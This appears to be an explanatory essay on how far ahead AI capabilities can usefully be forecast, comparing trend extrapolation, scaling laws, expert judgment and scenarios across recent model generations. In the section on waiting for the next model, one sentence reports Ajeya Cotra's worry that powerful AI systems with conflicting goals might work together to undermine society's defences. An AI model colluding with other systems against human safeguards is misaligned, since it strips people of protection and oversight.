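# Is It Worth Forecasting AI Capabilities Two Model Generations Ahead?

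## What counts as two model generations, and how capability forecasts are made

AI capability forecasting means estimating what future AI systems will be able to do, and when. Most of it now concerns large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, which companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google regularly replace with stronger ones. People who work with these models disagree about how far ahead it is worth looking. Some think one should reason only about the next model, because guesses about the one after it are too unreliable to be useful. This view is an informal working rule with no founding text. Others reply that many decisions take years to produce results, so anyone who refuses to look ahead has in effect forecast that nothing will change. Still others prepare for a range of outcomes rather than a single guess. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly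 about terminology, because "two models ahead" can mean a few months or more than three years.

### How long a generation lasts

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, GPT-5 about 29 months later in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra about 13 months after that, in September 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives each model a single score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-4 scores about 126 in one Epoch AI table and GPT-5 scores 150 in a later one. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166. Scores rose by about 24 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and about 16 from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, so the second gain was smaller in total but faster per month.

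Companies and journalists use the word "generation" loosely. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called GPT-6 Astra a "generational leap", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). But Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* applies much the same phrase to Claude Fable 5.2, a point release that followed Fable 5.1. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* counts by "model family" instead and lists three in 2026: GPT-5.5 in April, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 in September. By that count, a forecast made in April for two families ahead covered less than five months.

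A generation is shorter still if each new top-scoring model counts as one. GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models between then and June 2026, which led for a median of about seven weeks. Some of those changes of leader fall within the index's margin of error, and Epoch notes that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes, but two changes would still take only months.

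Numbered flagship models are the most consistent unit available for counting generations. The table shows the most recent steps at four companies, plus an earlier one each for OpenAI and Anthropic. The dates come from Epoch's list of models, except those for the GPT-6 launch and the newest Google and Alibaba models, which come from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

| Step | From | To | Months (about) |
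|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | March 2023 | August 2025 | 29 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | August 2025 | September 2026 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4 | February 2024 | May 2025 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4 to Claude Fable 5 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 |
| Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon | November 2025 | October 2026 | 11 |
| Qwen3-Max to Qwen4-Max | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 |

The latest step took between 11 and 14 months at all four companies. If OpenAI kept to 13 months per step, GPT-8, two generations after GPT-6, would arrive around November 2028. If the next two steps together took as long as the last two, it would arrive around March 2030.

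From here on, a model generation means the step from one numbered flagship to its numbered successor, with the months stated beside it. The flagships that OpenAI and Anthropic released in autumn 2026 do not add to the count, because both belong to generations that had already begun. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) dates GPT-6.2 to 17 November.

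The months matter because capabilities rise gradually rather than jumping with each new model number. Epoch AI puts the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 at about 8 points, and Lee scores GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. OpenAI had thus covered about three quarters of the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-6 by July 2026. Forecasting GPT-6 that month was much easier than forecasting it in August 2025, though both forecasts looked one generation ahead. Months therefore measure forecast distance, meaning how far ahead a forecast looks, better than model numbers do.

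### Two measures of capability

A capability forecast has to predict something measurable. Researchers usually compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Most models may score near zero on a new benchmark, but within a year or two the best models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish them, which researchers call saturation. Epoch AI had to use the benchmarks that mattered in each period when it compared the advance from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with the advance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and it conceded that no single objective measure exists.

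The ECI is an attempt to get round this by stitching many benchmarks together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that each model has one capability number, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which reflects how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. The model's expected score is then

score = σ(α(C − D))

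where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If C equals D, the model scores 50%. If C is far below D it scores close to zero, and if C is far above D it scores close to 100%.

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the formula reproduces those scores as closely as it can. Two models can be compared on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks. The formula doesn't include dates or computing power, so the steady rise in capability they find over time comes from the scores, not from an assumption in the formula.

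In their fit, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.1 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts a score of about 18% for GPT-4 and about 84% for GPT-5. Epoch publishes the index on a different scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150, but the logic is the same.

Forecasts stated in ECI points have three limitations. The scores are estimates, and Epoch's range for GPT-5, about 147 to 156, is more than half as wide as the step from GPT-5 to GPT-6. Epoch also refits the index as it adds models and benchmarks, which changes old scores. By November 2026, Globaia, a secondary site that charts Epoch's figures, had GPT-4 at 122 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, so comparing scores from different editions can mislead by several points. Finally, a single score hides how a model's abilities vary by field. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra leads on mathematics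 but trails Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering, 164 to 167.

A point on the index also has no everyday meaning. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch staff tried six models on their own work, including the two at the top of the ECI, and none met the standard for an employee.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, that range from very short to many hours long. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the time people needed. The model's task time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses a stated success rate, usually 50%. For example, if a model completes nearly all the ten-minute tasks, half of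 those that take a person three hours, and almost none that take a week, its 50% task time horizon is three hours. The three hours are human working time. The model may finish in minutes, and it fails half the tasks of that length.

The two measures track each other fairly well. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between their capability scores and the logarithm of METR's time horizons, checked it on models they had held back, and found a correlation with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). Their formula converts GPT-4's score to a time horizon of about four minutes and GPT-5's to about three hours, though METR's own measurements can differ. A steady climb on the ECI corresponds to repeated doubling in task length, so the same expected progress can look gradual on an ECI chart and explosive on a chart of task length.

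### Four ways of forecasting

The simplest method is trend extrapolation, in which forecasters measure a past rate of change and assume it continues. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 capability units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Extending their trend three years, to October 2028, gives a capability of about 4.4 and a task time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. They call this extrapolation naive because it doesn't account for what drives the trend. The forecast also depends a lot on which past period the forecaster uses. Epoch AI finds that the top ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Over 26 months, which is two generations at OpenAI's recent pace, the slower rate adds about 17 points and the faster one about 32.

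Scaling laws go one level deeper, to the ingredients of a model. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's average prediction error in training to its size, its data and the computing power behind it. A common form is

error = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the amount of training text, and E is a floor that no amount of either removes. Researchers train a series of small models, fit the constants, and calculate the error of a much larger model before anyone pays to train it. A forecaster who also has a view on how much computing power companies will buy can turn this into a forecast with dates. What comes out is an error rate at predicting text, and the step from there to particular abilities is a separate problem.

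A judgmental forecast is a probability or estimate that comes from a person or panel rather than a formula. Surveys of researchers, forecasting tournaments and prediction markets all produce them. These forecasts can use evidence that fits no equation, such as a rumoured delay or a new law, and can address questions for which no trend exists. They also depend on how the question is asked. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review the field for the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. (They disclose that language models did the main drafting and people checked it.) They describe a large survey in which the median researcher expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but did not expect the full automation of labour until 2116. The two outcomes sound nearly identical, but the answers are 69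 years apart. Even when the definition stays the same, the framing of the question can change the answer by ten to fifteen years.

Written scenarios describe a possible course of events in enough detail for readers to consider what they would do in it. *AI 2027*, a well-known example published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in 2025, follows an imagined AI company as its systems take over more and more of its own research. A scenario need not include a probability. Sarma and colleagues compare the practice to defence planning, where officials prepare for a contingency because it is plausible and would matter, without first agreeing on how likely it is. The danger is that each added event makes a scenario more vivid and persuasive but less likely to happen exactly as written.

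In practice, forecasters mix these methods. Panel members look at trend charts before they answer, and scenario writers take their dates from extrapolations. When several methods agree, the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they may all depend on the same few trends.

### Accuracy and usefulness

Whether a forecast is accurate and whether it was worth making are separate questions, though people often confuse them. Accuracy is how closely a forecast matches the outcome. For probabilistic forecasts, it includes calibration, which is how closely the forecaster's stated confidence matches how often they are right. A forecast's usefulness depends on whether it helps someone make a better decision and on the resources it took to make.

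How accurate a forecast must be to be worth making depends on the decision it informs. In a hypothetical case, a firm spends $50,000 of staff time on a forecast that has a one in ten chance of changing a large purchase. If the change is right, the firm saves $2 million; if it is wrong, the firm loses $2 million. A forecaster who is right six times in ten yields an expected gain of $40,000, which does not cover the cost. One who is right seven times in ten yields $80,000, which does. If the sums at stake were doubled, the weaker forecaster would also yield $80,000. A forecaster who is right less than five times in ten would lose the firm money on average, even if the forecast were free.

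A forecast can be accurate but useless for making decisions. Given the seven-week median, anyone could have correctly predicted for most of the past two years that the leading model would lose its place within six months. Sarma and colleagues make a related complaint about probabilities in general. An official who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given policy would change that chance. They want conditional forecasts, with one estimate if the government acts and another if it does not.

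A very imprecise forecast can still be good enough. The interval that Ho and colleagues give for October 2028 runs from 2.6 to 30 weeks, a factor of more than ten. Sarma and colleagues propose, as one trigger for governments to revise their assumptions, the point at which AI systems can complete multiweek software projects on their own. A trigger is a measured capability level that sets off an action agreed in advance. Both ends of the interval are past this one, though the low end only just. An official who accepted the trend, and was content with AI systems succeeding half the time, would therefore reach the same decision from either end. The main risk for the official is that the trend breaks, which the interval does not cover.

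The case for forecasting only the next model therefore depends on the claims that forecasts lose accuracy quickly with distance and that the remaining accuracy is too low for the decisions people face. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second. The case for forecasting further ahead is also incomplete. Some decisions have a long lead time, which is the time between deciding to prepare for something and having the preparation ready. A forecast would be valuable for those decisions, but that doesn't show that anyone can make one.

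## The case for reasoning only about the next model

Nobody has written out a full case for reasoning only about the next model, but parts of one have come from engineers who build products on AI models, a policy analyst who distrusts early regulation, a forecaster who is frank about the limits of forecasting, and two computer scientists who object to putting numbers on the risk of AI catastrophe. They make four arguments. First, a guess about the second model rests on a guess about the first, so errors compound. Second, waiting does little harm, because the next model will soon provide better evidence than any forecast. Third, people who forecast years ahead get few chances to check their predictions and improve. Fourth, guessing about distant models leaves less time for studying the ones that exist.

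Most of these people do look ahead, some by decades. They disagree with long-range forecasters mainly about what anyone should do based on a forecast.

### Errors carry over from one model to the next

AI companies use each model to help build its successor, and what customers pay for one model affects how much the company can spend on the next. A forecast about GPT-8 therefore depends on a forecast about GPT-7. This is a reason not to look two models ahead only if forecasts about the next model are wrong fairly often and the errors don't cancel out. A forecaster with a 70% chance of being right at each step has only about an even chance of being right at both.

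Dean Ball gives an example of a forecasting error about the kind of system, not just how capable it is. Ball is an analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and was the main staff writer of the White House's AI Action Plan. In a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he discussed continual learning, the ability to pick up new skills on the job. A person can work out the controls of an unfamiliar digger, and Ball was confident that the models of the time could do nothing similar without a lot of help.

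Developers might solve this by enlarging the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Or they might find a way for a model to update its own weights, the internal values that normally stay fixed after training. Ball thinks governing a model with a larger window would be much the same as before. If models could rewrite their own weights, the risks would be very different, because a model could change after a regulator had tested it. Anyone who writes rules today for a model two generations away has to guess which route developers will take, and widening the margin of error on a benchmark score doesn't help with that guess.

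A technology's effects on society are even harder to foresee. Ball points out that when the iPhone came out in 2007, people could easily predict that everyone would soon carry a web browser. Predicting Uber was much harder, because Uber depended on what other people would build once everyone had a phone.

Forecasts of release dates can go wrong in the same way. *What 2025 looks like* (2023) is a story about the near future by a member of the team that runs LessWrong, an online forum. The author wrote most of it in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, and stopped at 2025 because imagining anything five years away seemed impossible. The story still covers two generations, with OpenAI releasing GPT-5 during 2024 and GPT-6 in early 2025. GPT-5 arrived in August 2025, at least seven months later than in the story, and GPT-6 was about a year and a half late. The author had called the story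 plausible but not the most likely outcome, and said that after just six weeks they would probably write something different.

But a forecaster can avoid some of these errors by predicting what the best model will do by a certain date, whichever model that is. The projection by Ho and colleagues to October 2028 does this. It fails if their capability trend breaks, but it doesn't depend on a correct forecast of GPT-7. Compounding errors are therefore a stronger objection to detailed predictions about features, products and social effects than to projections of a single score.

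### Waiting for better evidence

The argument for waiting assumes that the next model will arrive soon, that it will settle questions forecasters can only guess at, and that the delay will do little harm. The argument is stronger if people would have to throw away whatever they built early.

Engineers often surround a model with extra instructions and software, known as scaffolding, to improve its performance. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, said in February 2026 on The Light Cone, a podcast from the start-up investor Y Combinator, that scaffolding might improve results by 10–20%, but that the next model then wipes out the gain. He has seen this happen repeatedly. A team can keep rebuilding the scaffolding or wait for the next model to bring the improvement without that work. If the next model is six months away, the team gets four months of use from scaffolding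 that takes two months to build, but only one month from scaffolding that takes five.

Cherny's team kept Claude Code in a plain text terminal partly because they couldn't think of an interface that would still be relevant in six months. They have also rewritten the program so often that no part of it is more than six months old.

He nevertheless advises company founders to look ahead. "We build for the model six months from now," he says, and he tells them to find tasks that today's model does badly and the next one will do well. When Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025, the tool wrote perhaps 10% of Cherny's own code, so the product depended on a forecast that models would improve. He admits that this wasn't obvious at the time.

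Model generations have recently taken 11 to 14 months, so six months is about half a generation, and in practice his rule covers little beyond the next release. But the rule is for designing products, and Anthropic looked further ahead when choosing which product to build. Cherny says the company had long bet on teaching models to code, then to use tools, then to use computers.

Customers have adopted similar rules. In Anthropic's *Office Hours*, a 2026 interview series, Cherny talks to Rahul Sengottuvelu, chief technology officer of the financial software company Ramp. Sengottuvelu tries to build for what will exist in three to six months, because a product for today's model may be out of date by the time it ships. He also talks of building for the next model "or the model after that", but he mostly describes leaving things out. Ramp's engineers removed scaffolding so many times that they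 learned to wait, except where the product had to work immediately. Waiting requires confidence that later models will need less help, but not a detailed forecast of what they will do.

Cherny's employer sells models and published the Ramp interview, so neither man is a neutral source on how fast models improve. Their evidence also comes from software, which a team can rewrite in weeks.

Ball makes a similar argument about laws, which are much harder to rewrite. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from the most powerful models. He thought parts of it were premature, and he didn't share its supporters' confidence about the exact nature of the risks. He also disliked that it identified dangerous models by the computing power used to train them, a test he expects to become outdated. About a month after the bill's final amendments, OpenAI released o1-preview, a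 model that reasons at length before it answers. It convinced Ball that superhuman mathematics or programming was close. Partly for that reason, he supported a successor bill, SB 53, in 2025.

Ball thinks the delay did little harm, because no catastrophe occurred in the meantime that SB 1047 would have prevented. That is weak evidence, because even if the bill would have removed a 5% yearly risk of disaster, 19 years out of 20 would pass without a disaster if it weren't in force. But his experience supports the other half of the argument, since he learned more from a single release than from months of debate about what future models might do.

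### Too few chances to learn

People get better at forecasting by making a prediction, seeing how it turns out and adjusting. In five years, someone who forecasts six months ahead can complete that cycle ten times, while someone who forecasts 26 months ahead, which is two generations at OpenAI's recent pace, can complete it twice.

In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (November 2023), Nuño Sempere of the forecasting group Samotsvety doubts that skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range forecasting. Short-range forecasters learn that things usually change more slowly than people expect, and this lesson may mislead them when they forecast several years ahead. Sempere calls it a Faustian bargain for an organisation to choose forecasters by their short-term records and trust their long-term forecasts, because nobody has tested their skill at that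 range.

He gives an example of how poor feedback can reward the wrong forecaster. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, and one forecaster says 2% every year while another says 0%. The catastrophe takes 50 years to arrive on average, and until then the forecaster who says 0% has the better record. A common scoring method adds up the squared gaps between forecasts and outcomes, so lower totals are better. If the catastrophe comes in year 50, the forecaster who said 2% finishes with a total of 0.98, barely better than the 1.00 of the forecaster who said 0%.

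The way people organise forecasting makes this worse, because many of those who make a long-range forecast have stopped forecasting by the time it can be checked. Sempere notes that forecasting platforms pay badly or not at all, so most participants are hobbyists who leave as their careers advance, and projects tend to end when the person running them moves on.

AI capabilities are a better subject for forecasting than rare catastrophes, because a forecast two generations ahead comes due in about two years and one person can make predictions about dozens of benchmarks at once. Those predictions tend to succeed or fail together, since they depend on the same few models, so a forecaster learns far less from 30 of them than from 30 independent predictions. Still, forecasters had few AI predictions to check when Sempere wrote, and many more have come due since.

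The best-known evidence for his view also concerns longer periods. He cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that the accuracy of experts' political and economic predictions fell towards chance at about five years, more than twice the span of two recent AI generations.

Sempere doesn't conclude that people should stop forecasting. He suspects that some of the alternatives, which include books, think-tank reports, online debate and deference to prominent thinkers, are worse. He hopes that, at best, tracking competing hypotheses in a disciplined way might let someone anticipate developments six months to two years sooner than they otherwise would. Two years is nearly two model generations at the current pace, so on his account the effort could be worthwhile even though the forecasters would remain poorly trained.

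### What forecasting takes time away from

Even people who use AI every day struggle to keep up with what it can already do. Cherny, who created Claude Code, says he was searching by hand for a memory leak, a fault that makes a program use more and more memory, when a colleague asked Claude Code to find it. Claude Code found it faster than he could. He told The Light Cone that his sense of the model's abilities is sometimes six months out of date. If he can fall that far behind, most organisations probably have plenty to learn from the models they already use.

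Ramp's engineers do this by reading traces, the step-by-step records of what a model did during a task. They work out which command the model should have run and why it didn't. Sometimes it lacked a tool or a piece of information, which they can fix that day. Anthropic reports that they rely on traces more than on overall benchmark scores. They also want to know exactly which problems the current model can't solve, so they can try them on the next one. Cherny keeps a similar set of tests for every new release. This work is useful immediately and also makes the next model easier to judge.

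Long-range speculation can also direct effort towards the wrong kind of system. Sempere observes that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had worked on the dangers of advanced AI for many years, did not foresee or prepare for the rise of large language models. He also complains that many forecasting questions are unconnected to any decision. For instance, the forecasting site Metaculus asked how many research papers on language processing would appear in one online archive between 2021 and 2030, and the answer seems unlikely to change what anyone does.

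*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that concern about human extinction draws public attention away from harms people can observe today, and that people should dismiss long-range forecasts made with low confidence.

Forecasting sometimes competes with the study of present systems for people and money, as these arguments assume, but much of the work serves both. Sempere wants researchers to collect better data on model size, cost and benchmark performance because forecasters need it, and the same data would help anyone trying to understand current models. None of these writers estimates how many hours people spend on distant forecasts. If a company has three people who understand its models, assigning one of them to write scenarios for 2029 is a serious loss, but the loss would be small for a government department with hundreds of analysts.

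### How much confidence a policy needs

Some people whose arguments support the next-model view also forecast much further ahead. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ball put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at upwards of 80%, perhaps 90%. By superintelligence he means AI that is robustly better than the best humans at every kind of mental work. In *How I Approach AI Policy*, he guesses that the more transformative systems he has in mind will first appear between 2029 and 2035, though he would not be at all surprised if they came much later.

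Dean Ball would bet his own money on his view of the future, but he thinks a law that affects millions of people requires considerably more confidence. For him, being 60 or 70% sure isn't enough, particularly when he expects that view to keep changing. Rules are also hard to undo, and he worries that an early mistake could lock society into a bad arrangement. So he favours small steps now and no "big ambitious steps yet". According to Wiblin's summary, *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal* (2025), the measures Ball supports include transparency requirements and protection for whistleblowers, because they would help in almost any future.

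Ball's position depends on the difference between knowing that something will happen and knowing what form it will take. Someone can be almost certain that AI will become far more capable and still have no idea which rules would suit it. So an accurate forecast of capability two generations ahead would not change his mind unless it also showed what kind of system to expect.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a similar standard to forecasts of human extinction from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a government has to justify costly policies to the people who bear the costs, and that nobody can justify a figure for the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can use physics to calculate the risk from large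 asteroids, but extinction by AI has no comparable past cases or theory. That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median expert forecaster put it at 0.38%.

Track records cannot show whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, one who knows the true probability of every event and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. The second overstates every very rare risk, sometimes by a factor of thousands. They calculate that showing reliably that the first is better, using one standard scoring method, would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts.

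Molly Hickman, who works at Metaculus, disagrees in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), arguing that probabilities for rare or unique events are useful in general and can be useful for policy too.

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, their argument gives little support to stopping at the next model, because it is more about what is being forecast than how far ahead. A probability of extinction from the next model would be just as hard to justify as one from the model after it. They also accept forecasts of capability milestones, because these are common enough for forecasters to build a track record. They even agreed with a 96% forecast on Metaculus that machines would match humans by 2040, because the question defined this by performance in graduate exams. Their complaint was that exam results are such a poor guide to real work that the forecast hardly mattered for policy.

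### Waiting is also a forecast

People who forecast only the next model still have to make decisions that will outlast it. A school that buys a five-year software licence or a ministry that sets a ten-year training budget assumes something about later models. If nobody has discussed those models, the assumption is usually that they will be roughly like today's. That is also a forecast, and probably a poor one, given how quickly the measured abilities of AI have risen.

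The philosopher Toby Ord says it is a common mistake to treat "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual (*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, interview, July 2026). He thinks transformative AI is probably a decade away, so his objection doesn't depend on expecting it soon.

Vox's *Where AI Predictions Go Wrong*, a 2024 article that criticises both enthusiasts and sceptics, argues that nobody understands which problems larger models will solve. If that is right, nobody can confidently promise new abilities or set limits on them. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay makes a similar point, asking how the two can be sure that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary if forecasts are so unreliable.

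The best reply is that a company can carry on as it is by default without believing that nothing will change, as long as it is ready to change course when the next model arrives. The assumption of no change then lasts only a few months and is easy to correct. Cherny's team changes course in this way when it rewrites its product, and Ball did so when he supported SB 53.

Reasoning about just the next model is enough only if people can change course in the time between that model and the one after it. Suppose an agency needs 18 months to prepare for some new ability, and the next two flagship models will arrive 13 and 26 months from now. If the agency waits to see the first model before it starts, it will be ready in month 31, five months after the second model arrives. If preparation takes six months instead, the agency will be ready in month 19, seven months before the second model arrives.

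Ball accepts that some preparations can't wait. His main example is encryption. Researchers have very good reason to believe that powerful quantum computers could break the codes that protect most communications, so governments and companies are replacing those codes before such machines exist. He also wants early work on defences against biological and cyber attacks. In these cases the threat is clear enough to prepare for even though its date is uncertain.

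The reply also fails when a default is hard to reverse. Ball worries about lock-in, and doing nothing can cause it too, because companies build businesses around the absence of rules and then have a reason to defend it. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ball for 80,000 Hours, says that acting early gives governments time to see how their rules work and improve them. He also doubts that AI will settle down soon enough for anyone to wait for a clear view. But he concedes that governments often pass rules and then neglect to update them, which makes acting early riskier.

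Finally, the next model has to give some warning of what the one after it will do. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and another speaker discuss how society could prepare for dangerous models. The other speaker says that society can build up its defences gradually if weaker dangerous models spread first, but that the task is much harder if the first one to spread is already very strong. Cotra isn't sure that gradual preparation would work even in the easier case, because powerful AI systems whose goals conflict with ours might work together to undermine the defences. Anyone who relies on the next model for a warning is therefore already guessing that the one after it won't be dangerous in some way that the next model gave no sign of.

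## The case for looking several generations ahead

Some people prefer to state their assumptions about later models and check them. They give four reasons. People who judge AI by what it does badly today tend to expect too little of it. A project that takes years will have to work with models that don't exist yet. Forecasters who write down their reasoning can see what to change when new evidence arrives. And forecasting can help people plan even if many of the guesses turn out wrong.

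### Failures that don't last

*Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (2026), a post on Michael Dickens's blog Philosophical Multicore, questions the common assumption that AI will get better at what it already does, such as coding, but won't learn to do anything new, such as strategic planning or physical work. Dickens thinks this is a bolder prediction than it looks. AI systems couldn't write working code until 2021, and at first they wrote only short snippets that a person had to check. By 2025 they could write code on their own. In 2021 they couldn't reliably do arithmetic, but by August 2026 they were settling century-old mathematical conjectures, though nearly always by finding counterexamples. If AI has kept gaining new skills, the simplest extrapolation is that it will gain more.

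Some failures disappear within a single generation. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison quotes Cherny recalling in 2025 that, a year earlier, Claude struggled to write correct terminal commands and could work for only seconds or minutes at a time. A three-year project designed around those weaknesses would have been out of date after one year.

But Dickens chose abilities that are impressive today, so every failure on his list is one that AI has overcome. A fairer test would start with a list of failures from several years ago and count how many remain. Some of them do. *My AI Predictions 2023 − 2026* (2023), by someone who worked at robotics start-ups, predicted that models would begin to update themselves from daily use in 2024. When the same person checked 27 months after writing, this still hadn't happened. It is reasonable to expect some, but not all, of today's failures to disappear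 within two generations.

### Projects that outlast their first model

Dickens is especially doubtful about long projects that divide the work according to what AI can do now. Suppose an institute needs both literature reviews and new experiments. AI is good at the reviews, so the institute spends three years building tools for them and leaves the experiments to its staff. If a new flagship model arrives every 13 months, the institute will spend the last ten months of the project using a model two generations newer than the one it started with. By then its review tools may be obsolete, and AI may be much better at designing experiments.

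In 2023, "LLM whisperers" knew special ways of phrasing requests that got better results from language models, and others put a lot of effort into learning them. Within a couple of years, models understood plain requests well enough that the skill had little value.

The advice is close to what Cherny and Ramp's engineers already do when they leave out software that the next model will make unnecessary. But they can change course in weeks, and someone halfway through a long training course can't. Dickens offers that person little guidance because he declines to predict which skills AI will gain or in what order. He questions the common advice to leave software for a manual trade, and says he wouldn't be surprised if robot electricians outperformed the best humans by 2029. By contrast, Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, put software engineering among the first jobs that AI would automate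 in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), and expected plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons to be automated later. Their disagreement suggests that a school-leaver's choice of career depends heavily on progress in robotics, but it doesn't settle which career to choose.

So a long project needs some assumption about later models, and the fact that skills change doesn't tell anyone what to assume.

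### Reasoning from what is possible

*What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) compares two methods of forecasting AI capabilities. The first extrapolates trends from what AI can do now. The second estimates what a task ought to require in principle, such as computing power, data and feedback, using the human brain as a guide.

Erdil thinks people keep making the mistake of imagining future AI as present AI with better quality and a lower price. His first example is an influential 2013 economics paper in which Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated which jobs computers could take over. They assumed that a programmer would have to write rules for every situation, but developers then built systems that learned procedures nobody had written. For most of the 2010s, the best systems made predictions from labelled examples, so economists started to describe AI as a "prediction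 machine" shortly before systems that generate text and images became the main form of AI. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do, which left out programming, mathematics, question answering and image generation.

Erdil faults a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu for basing a ten-year forecast on which tasks AI could affect, and what automation cost, in the early 2020s. Acemoglu expected AI to raise economic output by about 0.7% over the ten years. In Erdil's rough reconstruction, language models could affect about 20% of tasks, measured by wages, and automation would pay for itself in about 23% of those, which leaves 4.6% of tasks. Companies would save about 30% of labour costs on these tasks, or 15% of total costs, because labour makes up about half of the total. A 15% saving raises productivity on those tasks by about 17.6%, and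 17.6% of 4.6% is about 0.8%. Erdil considers this reasonable for a technology that is just a better language model.

Erdil says extrapolation is often more reliable for predicting how fast AI will improve at tasks it can already do to some minimal standard. He prefers the second method for tasks that AI can't do at all, or does very poorly. Because he expects most of AI's future economic value to come from those tasks, he thinks forecasters who only extrapolate will greatly underestimate AI's effects.

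The formula behind the ECI shows why a low score can mislead. Suppose a hypothetical benchmark has a slope of 3, and the best model's capability is 1.2 units below the benchmark's difficulty. That model scores about 3%, up from about 0.5% a year earlier. Extending that rise in a straight line gives a score of about 7% after 26 months. If capability instead keeps rising by 0.55 units a year, the rate that Ho and colleagues found, the score reaches about 49%. A forecaster can therefore work from a low score by extrapolating capability instead of the score. If every model scores zero, though, the scores don't show how far capability is below the benchmark's difficulty, so the formula can't produce a date.

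For tasks like these Erdil turns to the brain, which proves that a physical system can do them. He lists four things that should together be enough to build an artificial neural network for any mental task a person can do:

- about 10^15 calculations per second while the system is running, a rough estimate of what the brain performs;
- about 10^24 calculations for training, because a person lives for about a billion seconds by the age of 30;
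- as much training data as a person takes in over a lifetime of learning;
- a learning algorithm much smaller than 100 megabytes, which a search could discover with far fewer than 10^45 calculations.

Erdil derives the limits on the algorithm from evolution. The genome is far too small to store the brain's trillions of connections, so he reasons that it must contain something more like instructions for learning. The figure of 10^45 is a physical ceiling on the useful computation evolution could have done to find those instructions. He says developers already have enough computing power and data for most tasks, so they lack only an algorithm as good as the brain's.

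Nobody knows how much computation it will take to find an algorithm for human-level AI. Erdil assumes the answer is equally likely to fall in each factor of ten between the amount developers had already used, which he puts somewhere from 10^26 to 10^30 calculations, and a ceiling of 10^45. He expects the total to grow a thousandfold by the end of the decade. Starting from 10^30, that covers three of the 15 remaining factors of ten, or 20%. He then halves this in case his model is wrong, which leaves a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks the true chance is significantly higher, because developers could make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

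Erdil also uses the brain to guess which tasks AI will master first. Evolution spent hundreds of millions of years improving sight and movement but has had little time to improve mathematical ability, so he expects AI to match people at mathematics sooner. This is a version of Moravec's paradox, that tasks hard for people are often easy for computers, and vice versa. One clue he uses is that top mathematicians are far better than the average person, which suggests to him that evolution hasn't optimised the skill much.

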